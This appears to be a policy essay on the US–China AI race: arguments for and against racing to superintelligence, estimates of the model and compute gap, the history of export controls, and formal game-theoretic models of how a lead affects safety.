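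Katzke and Futerman (2025) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that whatever makes superintelligence attractive also makes the race to build it dangerous. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower the rest of their country, so an American victory might end the democracy that supporters of the race hope to defend. Rivals would have strong reasons to steal the system to keep pace or, if they couldn't, to attack before it was finished.

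They also show why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it cares only about its own survival and considers both outcomes equally fatal, it will build one. It would hold back only if something, such as an agreement with reliable inspections, reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%. Understanding the danger is therefore not enough to stop a government from racing if it distrusts its rival.

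*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) addresses the argument to scholars of international relations. A country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new because no earlier weapon had goals of its own.

They also respond to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a healthy lead and spend part of it on safety. They doubt that China would do nothing while the United States approached superintelligence, or that the United States could then impose its terms without unacceptable losses. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment, though this objection applies to one government and another might show more.

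Dung co-wrote two of these papers and a third with Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* According to its subtitle, self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Because of this overlap, the papers' agreement counts for less than it would among people who had worked separately.

### How the race story took hold

Whether a state should hold back depends a lot on whether its rival is racing. American technology companies feature in much of the history of the idea that China is racing. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 Amodei told senators that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. The following year a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

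In 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. According to Abiri, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that a lack of energy could drive developers abroad.

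Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in his study "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, think that some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating. They compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with special access to information and something to gain inflated a foreign threat.

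AI developers stand to gain lighter regulation, protection from state laws and quicker access to electricity. Chip sellers' interests are more divided, because a race to build data centres brings more orders but fear of China also leads to export controls. Abiri notes that new restrictions in 2025 cost Nvidia $8 billion of sales in one quarter.

A company can profit from a true claim, so the evidence about China has to be judged separately. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to AGI yet: governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found far less secrecy and control than in the nuclear arms race. They are right, but the US government's brief export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were a step towards more of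 both.

Abiri is more inclined to see a race on both sides. In 2018 Xi Jinping was already urging China to take the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI before release, though they kept security assessments and strict censorship. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. It fits a government that wants strong AI and doesn't want to fall behind, which is far less than a sprint to superintelligence. If that is China's position, an American sprint could start a race that isn't yet under way.

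### When AI speeds up its own development

A few months' lead might matter much more in the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects, because a small lead at the start could soon become very large. Abiri mentions this possibility but answers it with examples from chemical weapons and biotechnology, neither of which could improve itself.

A better reply, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that a country would need a very large lead to dominate its rivals. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leading model or sabotaging its data centres. When the paper appeared, people generally rated AI companies' security at two or three out of five, where five is enough to keep out the most capable states.

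Even if the gap did open up, the leader would have to stay in control of its own systems, and very fast progress makes that harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, rivals can see what is coming and keep up, while if it improves suddenly, the first country may gain a decisive advantage but will have had the least time to learn how to control what it has built.

This makes winning less attractive, but a short lead still has some value. If AI improves suddenly, whoever is slightly ahead will face the problem of control first, and a careful developer would be better than a careless one. Theft might also help a follower less if the leader replaces its models every few weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves call the question open. But a lead of a few months is too short for the pause in Aschenbrenner's plan, so it could decide who takes the greatest risks without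 giving them enough time to reduce those risks.

### Export controls combined with strict regulation

A government could keep advanced chips from China and still make its own companies pass demanding safety tests. This is roughly what Amodei wants, and much of Abiri's argument is compatible with it. If good rules barely slow development, as Abiri argues, a country can have both the rules and the lead. The labels, liability and model testing he recommends would all be in place at home. He also cites with approval proposals for stronger export controls on tools and knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, though he doubts that chip controls work.

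The other critics also allow for this combination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing gives a state two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its rivals. The combination keeps only the second. Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Several of their arguments still apply. The lead would probably remain short, and Chinese engineers might keep learning to get more out of scarce chips. American rules would not bind Chinese developers or anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Ordinary safety tests would not prevent the concentration of power, because a small group of people would still control a superintelligence that passed them all.

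The rival's reaction is harder to deal with. A careful leader and a reckless one may look much the same to Beijing, since both withhold chips and say they intend to stay ahead, and this can start a security dilemma. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing the development of others. Stricter safety tests for American companies would not have addressed that complaint.

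## How large the American lead is, and how much of it export controls explain

In late 2026, most estimates put the best American models three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, which by a simple calculation should give it a lead of well over a year. Supporters of export controls blame loopholes for the shortfall, while critics see it as a sign that the controls don't work.

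### What the measurements show

One of the latest estimates, dated December 3, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, had scored at least as well. He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leader by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

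The same method gives no clear trend over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets similar results with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag equaled 8 points on the index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

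The gap looks wider on particular skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on an Epoch test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

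In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They also report that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, is good at building complete software attacks without help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. Those five months are only a rough guide to the gap, since the two models may not be equally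 good at building such attacks.

Dan Wang estimates in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026) that American laboratories lead by six to nine months, which is at the upper end of the range of estimates.

The Stanford AI Index figures that Abiri uses are now mainly of historical interest, since they end in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. If that is right, Abiri's figures end close to the most favorable point for his argument. By Raschka's method, however, DeepSeek-R1 was further behind at its release than either of the recent Kimi models was at its own, which suggests almost the opposite.

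### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the tests cover. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working software attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A cybersecurity test of that model would therefore understate what Moonshot knows how to build. American companies can also limit what their public models will do, so a gap in hacking ability partly reflects what each company chose to release.

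The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on material very close to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. But there are fewer private tests, and they are harder for outsiders to check.

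Even two indexes from the same firm can rank the same models differently. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model became available in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index, above Fable 5.1 (53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). On the index Raschka used, K3.1 Pro was only level with Fable 5.1. He avoided the Intelligence Index because its tests change between versions, which makes it more useful for ranking new models than for measuring a trend.

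SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* uses another method to account for changing tests. It chooses benchmarks for each period and sets the best score on each to 100. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind 29 days later, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service 12 days before the weights came out, so counting from the start of that access would shorten the lag at release to 52 days.

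Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure and nearly three months behind Kimi. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. If this continues, comparisons based on open-weight models will make China look further behind than it is.

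Unreleased models create a larger uncertainty, and counting them would probably widen the American lead. Raschka warns that companies may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. His chart also covers only publicly available closed models, so it omits models like Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The longer American companies hold back their strongest systems, the more the public figures understate their lead, unless Chinese companies hold back theirs for as long.

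An estimate of three to nine months describes the gap between products, which is the relevant gap for what customers, criminals or ordinary companies can use. The gap between models kept private matters more for which government could first get a decisive military ability, and outsiders can't measure it.

### The gap in compute

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, does about one-seventh as much computing as Nvidia's B300, and half as much as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will therefore produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

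In May, Anthropic cited the same figure from an earlier analysis of the two companies' plans. That analysis projected that Huawei's share would fall to 2% in 2027. The share would fall because Nvidia's output is growing faster, even if Huawei makes more compute in 2027 than in 2026.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because export controls keep China from getting the best lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, designs that do more low-precision calculations, and systems that link 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia links 72 at full speed in a single rack. But larger chips have more defects, and chips spread across a large system cannot all exchange data as quickly. Huawei also wants to stack layers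 of circuits, but this won't reach its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to do it in 2028.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, because American companies also use chips that Google and Amazon design, and Chinese companies have many Nvidia chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. Dan Wang also gives a ratio of about seven, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine. The Epoch figures are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes chips that its companies rent in other countries.

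Anthropic cites a study's forecast that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthens its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute.

The difference is just as visible at individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China by AI computing capacity. They estimate that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and will remain far behind until at least 2028.

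### What the compute gap should be worth in months

A rough formula converts a compute advantage into time:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The follower's compute is growing too. If both countries multiply their training compute by four every year, a follower with a quarter of America's compute will reach today's American level in one year, and one with a sixteenth will reach it in two.

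If training compute grows fourfold a year, the elevenfold advantage corresponds to a lag of ln(11) ÷ ln(4), or 1.73 years, which is about 21 months. If compute grows fivefold a year, the lag is ln(11) ÷ ln(5), or about 18 months. Both results lie within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure, so the company's estimate is reasonable as arithmetic, provided that compute is all that matters.

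The largest training runs grew roughly four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, and that pace may not last. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that for a while if developers give each run a larger share of their chips or more time, but not indefinitely. Slower growth makes the lag longer, because the follower needs more time to reach the leader's present level.

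| Compute ratio | Lag in months if training compute grows 2.5× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (lower estimate for the two countries in 2026) | 25 | 17 | 15 |
| 9 (higher estimate for 2026) | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| 11 (forecast with tighter restrictions) | 31 | 21 | 18 |
| 25 (Nvidia against Huawei alone) | 42 | 28 | 24 |

Even the smallest figure in the table is well above any measured lead. By the same formula, with growth of four to five times a year, a lead of three to nine months corresponds to a compute advantage of only 1.4 to 3.3 times. Chinese developers are doing about as well as the formula would predict if they had two to six times the compute they have.

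The formula accounts for some of this because it treats each country as one developer, but several American companies divide the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. The quality of a country's best model depends on how much compute its best-equipped laboratory uses for training and experiments, and the ratio between the two countries on that measure may be much lower than seven.

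### How Chinese developers made up the difference

**Smuggling** has been larger than many people assumed. According to data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That is about five times the maximum power that Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus can supply to AI computing (286 megawatts). Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Anthropic writes that US officials and news reports say DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on chips that American companies may not sell to China.

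Renting chips abroad was legal for most of this period because American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of a million H100 chips and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei's total chip output in 2026 is equivalent to only about 750,000 H100s. The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule on rented chips, so it is now probably too high.

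Distillation's contribution to Chinese developers' progress is harder to establish. Anthropic cites admissions from China. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher said that it spared them the work of building their own training data. Copying a model's answers still takes compute, so distillation can supplement a supply of chips but cannot fully replace it.

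Kimi K3.1 Pro is the main evidence on the other side. She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that Chinese developers released little of note for more than two months after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and many people concluded that Chinese progress had depended on it. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, a clearly better model, with the defences in place. The article also quotes the company as saying that the leap in performance of its previous model, K3, came from original changes to the architecture.

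This does count against the claim that Chinese models are *only* copies, but it doesn't show that distillation is unimportant. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it would keep anything K3 had learned by distillation before the defences were in place. Moonshot also has an interest in crediting its own engineers, just as Anthropic has an interest in crediting Claude.

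Skill and efficiency explain part of the catching up. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Strategy* and Abiri both argue that Chinese companies responded to the chip shortage by making more efficient AI. Anthropic replies that developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and that those methods make every chip more productive, so the country with more chips gains more from them. This is a good argument when both sides have the same methods. But a follower can also save a lot of compute by learning which approaches worked for the leader and skipping the ones that failed, and export rules can do little to prevent that.

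In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert is surprised that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their developers have. He thinks open developers are very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. He expects the longer-term outcome to depend more on economics than on ability, because only companies with real revenue can keep paying for larger models.

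The compute gap could also come to matter more. Parrack argues that as AI systems take over more AI research, extra chips will become something like extra researchers, so more compute will increasingly mean faster progress. In that case, the past few years would be a poor guide to how long China can stay close.

### The rules since 2025

The United States restricted sales of some chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the broader policy to an autumn 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who named computing among the technologies most important to national security. The controls then tightened steadily for two years.

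Nvidia repeatedly designed chips that fell just inside the limits, including the H20, which the Trump administration blocked from sale to China in the spring of 2025. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argued in response that such measures "might buy time" but were no substitute for keeping talented immigrants and investing in research and education. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) instead criticized officials for taking months to act on warnings, a delay that it said had until recently allowed chips well suited to running AI models to keep flowing to China.

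By December 2025, Trump was offering to let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the one his administration had blocked that spring. The government was now treating chips partly as a source of revenue and a bargaining tool.

Attention then moved to rented chips. The House had passed its bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate did not pass it. The success of Kimi K3 in the summer drew attention to the remote-access loophole. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, then began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that by November 16 the bureau had issued an "interim final rule", which lets an agency act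 first and consider public comments afterwards.

At the start of December 2026, the United States lets companies sell China some advanced chips under licence, and has a new policy of stopping Chinese companies from renting them elsewhere. Congress is considering more bills, one on remote access and another on chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls with China and enforcing them strictly. Rhodium expects Washington to end up somewhere in between.

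### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics say that export controls give China the strongest possible reason to build its own chip industry, and they are partly right. CSIS found that the controls sped up an effort already under way, and Huawei gains customers whenever a Chinese company can't buy from Nvidia. By late November 2026, Huawei had become central to China's AI plans, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026).

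Anthropic answers that Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. The Made in China 2025 strategy and the state's main chip investment fund both began years before the 2022 controls, and despite that spending China still can't make enough of the most advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's own efforts and called the effect of receiving them "huge, really huge". The executive presumably wanted to buy the chips and so is not a neutral source, but neither are the Chinese officials who say the controls are futile.

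The two sides are partly talking about different things, effort and output. Controls can make China try harder and still leave it with fewer chips, because they also withhold the machines it needs to make them. Output is what matters, and Huawei produces only 4% as much compute as Nvidia, nowhere near enough to replace what the controls keep out. Somala and Bye think China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

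The answer therefore depends on when compute matters most. If AI becomes transformative by 2028, as Anthropic predicts, China will be short of chips then, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s will come too late to change much. If the decisive period comes in the mid-2030s, the United States may have used up its best leverage early and helped create a competitor it can no longer cut off.

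### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. On that budget, Alibaba couldn't have bought as many chips as Microsoft even without controls. But its budget may be smaller partly because the controls limit what it can buy, so the two causes are not fully separate.

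The export rules kept changing, and officials enforced them unevenly. A measured gap reflects the chips companies bought before each restriction, those they smuggled or rented, and those Washington permitted at the time. Models trained on new chips also come out long after the chips are delivered. Nobody can point to a date when a well-enforced policy began and compare the gap before and after.

The lead in models may be a poor measure of what export controls do. RAND argues that controls are more likely to hold back a whole AI industry than to stop a single training run. A determined company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model, but the country may still lack the chips to run many experiments, support several strong laboratories and serve hundreds of millions of users. She Zongming observes that between late July and K3.1 Pro's release in October, Chinese developers released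 only the lighter "Flash" versions of their models. A shortage of compute could explain this, but so could ordinary differences in release schedules.

RAND judges that the export controls have substantially slowed China down. This is persuasive for compute, because the controls directly limit the quality and number of chips Huawei can make. The controls explain much less of the lead in models. American companies were richer and already ahead before 2022, and China has stayed within months of them with a small fraction of the chips.

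The next year should provide a better test of export controls than the last four. Parekh says that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, and he expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. If Chinese models are still only three months behind at the end of 2027, loopholes can't have been the main reason they kept up. A wider gap would support Anthropic's account, but it wouldn't show which of the three measures had worked. The smuggled chips already in China will also keep running.

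## What mathematical models of a race say about leads and safety

Supporters of an American lead say the country could use the extra time for safety work. Most attempts to estimate how much safety a lead would add build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, the gain in safety depends as much on the follower's hostility as on the size of the lead.

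### A race between two teams

Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds a very powerful AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. If the winner chose s = 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for both teams.

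A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if its rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity, e, is the loss a team suffers when its rival wins safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader's is higher by Δ. This lead is measured in safety rather than months: it is how much more careful than the follower the leader can be before the two finish level. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the follower can do one of two things:

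- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. This matches the paper's result, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives as a special case of a more general model.

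Some made-up numbers show how the lead and enmity pull against each other.

| | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety Δ/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Longer lead, more enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

A longer lead reduces risk only if enmity grows by a smaller percentage than the lead does. In this example, the policy lengthens the lead by 50%, which cuts the risk by a third if enmity stays the same. If enmity also rises by 50%, to 0.75, the benefit disappears, and if it rises to 0.9, the risk is higher than before.

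Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation. If the United States leads, that enmity is how bad the Chinese government thinks an American victory would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would be dangerous. A promise of "unquestioned" dominance probably raises enmity for the second reason. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreement on common aims.

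Supporters of export controls can reasonably reply that the model caps enmity at 1, so if China already thinks an American victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, its hostility can't grow much. If enmity starts at 0.9, lengthening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.22 to at least 0.30, even if the follower's enmity rises to 1. Export controls are most likely to backfire when relations are still fairly good.

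### What each side knows, and how many compete

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill and resources mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
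|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know. The first row fits this, but the last row doesn't, an exception acknowledged in the body of the paper. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks. When they also know each other's, teams take risks if their capabilities are similar. Which is worse depends on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters.

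Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, because it becomes more likely that one of them is close behind the leader. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a small advantage only makes victory more likely. The more luck there is, the less a state gains by cutting corners and the more careful both sides are. Openness also becomes safer than secrecy, except in races where even a small advantage nearly guarantees victory.

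The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a similar mistake would be easier to make with AI.

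Another of their results complicates the argument that the world is safer if a democracy leads. They assume that democracies try harder than autocracies to avoid a disaster. Even so, in their model a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting.

### A follower who can still win

In the original model, a longer lead reduces safety only if enmity also rises. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a longer lead can reduce safety even without a rise in enmity. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait to learn more, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that is behind may still win if it acts first and gets lucky.

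They compare the follower to a runner near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader has a good chance of winning without a short cut, but one slightly behind can win only by taking one. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower's technology already works quite well. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, a gap is safer.

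As a lead grows, a hostile follower may at first take more risks with safety, and give up only when the lead is larger still. China has strong laboratories and is months behind, so it looks more like a follower that might take those risks than one that would give up. That is a judgement about where China falls in the model, which the paper doesn't test.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks with safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or when their competitor had already chosen it. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, and a government has far more to lose than a participant in an experiment.

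Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither uses the technology while one is behind, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using the most powerful version. Larger cuts would reduce the overall risk. At higher enmity, states are more willing to use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

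A leader might also give up part of its advantage in return for the follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

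### What happens after somebody wins

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions count. But a country that loses by six months could still finish its own system and launch it with fewer safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by treating overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more, because each side benefits less from its own care and the loser is likely to have taken fewer precautions.

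This is a serious problem for the idea of giving up some of a lead to improve safety. In the first example above, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the follower, trying to keep up, chooses 0.2. If only the leader's choice determines the outcome, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.4. If both choices count equally, it falls to 0.3, even before either side responds to the new rule by taking fewer precautions. The leader would need to stop the follower from launching or persuade it to be more careful, and the original model includes neither option.

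### A lead can make a mutual pause harder

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. Catastrophe has a 15% chance of occurring if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let the loss from a catastrophe exceed the gain from victory, as it presumably would if humanity went extinct.

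The formulas can show how a lead affects a mutual pause, for example when the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part.

When the two states are level, each will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it will always keep to the pause, because it expects to win anyway. But the follower will keep to it only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good, because it will probably lose if both states keep to the pause.

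If both states put the figure at 2, the outcomes are as follows:

| | What the states do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Level, and they trust each other | Both pause | 0% |
| Level, without trust | Both race | 15% |
| One has a lead of 0.2 | Leader pauses, follower races | About 6% |

The lead makes the world safer than a race between equals but rules out the safest outcome, an agreement between the two states. Whether the lead is worth having therefore depends on how likely an agreement would have been without it. If an agreement was unlikely, as Aschenbrenner believes, the lead is an improvement. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, they will pause regardless of which is ahead.

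Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, whereas governments can change course when they see what a rival is doing.

### Races without a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Two companies keep improving their AI and earn more as they do, while safety knowledge advances at a steady but slower speed. Whenever the most capable system is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

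A leader in this model may choose to stop and let the follower catch up if it expects both of them to hold back once they are level. If it expects the follower to keep racing, waiting only gives away the lead. In one example, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to such a leader and racing on is worth 0.3448, so it races.

The main result is a condition under which restraint is possible. Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α how fast a company's profits grow with its own progress, and β how fast they shrink with its rival's.

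- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint fails and both companies race.
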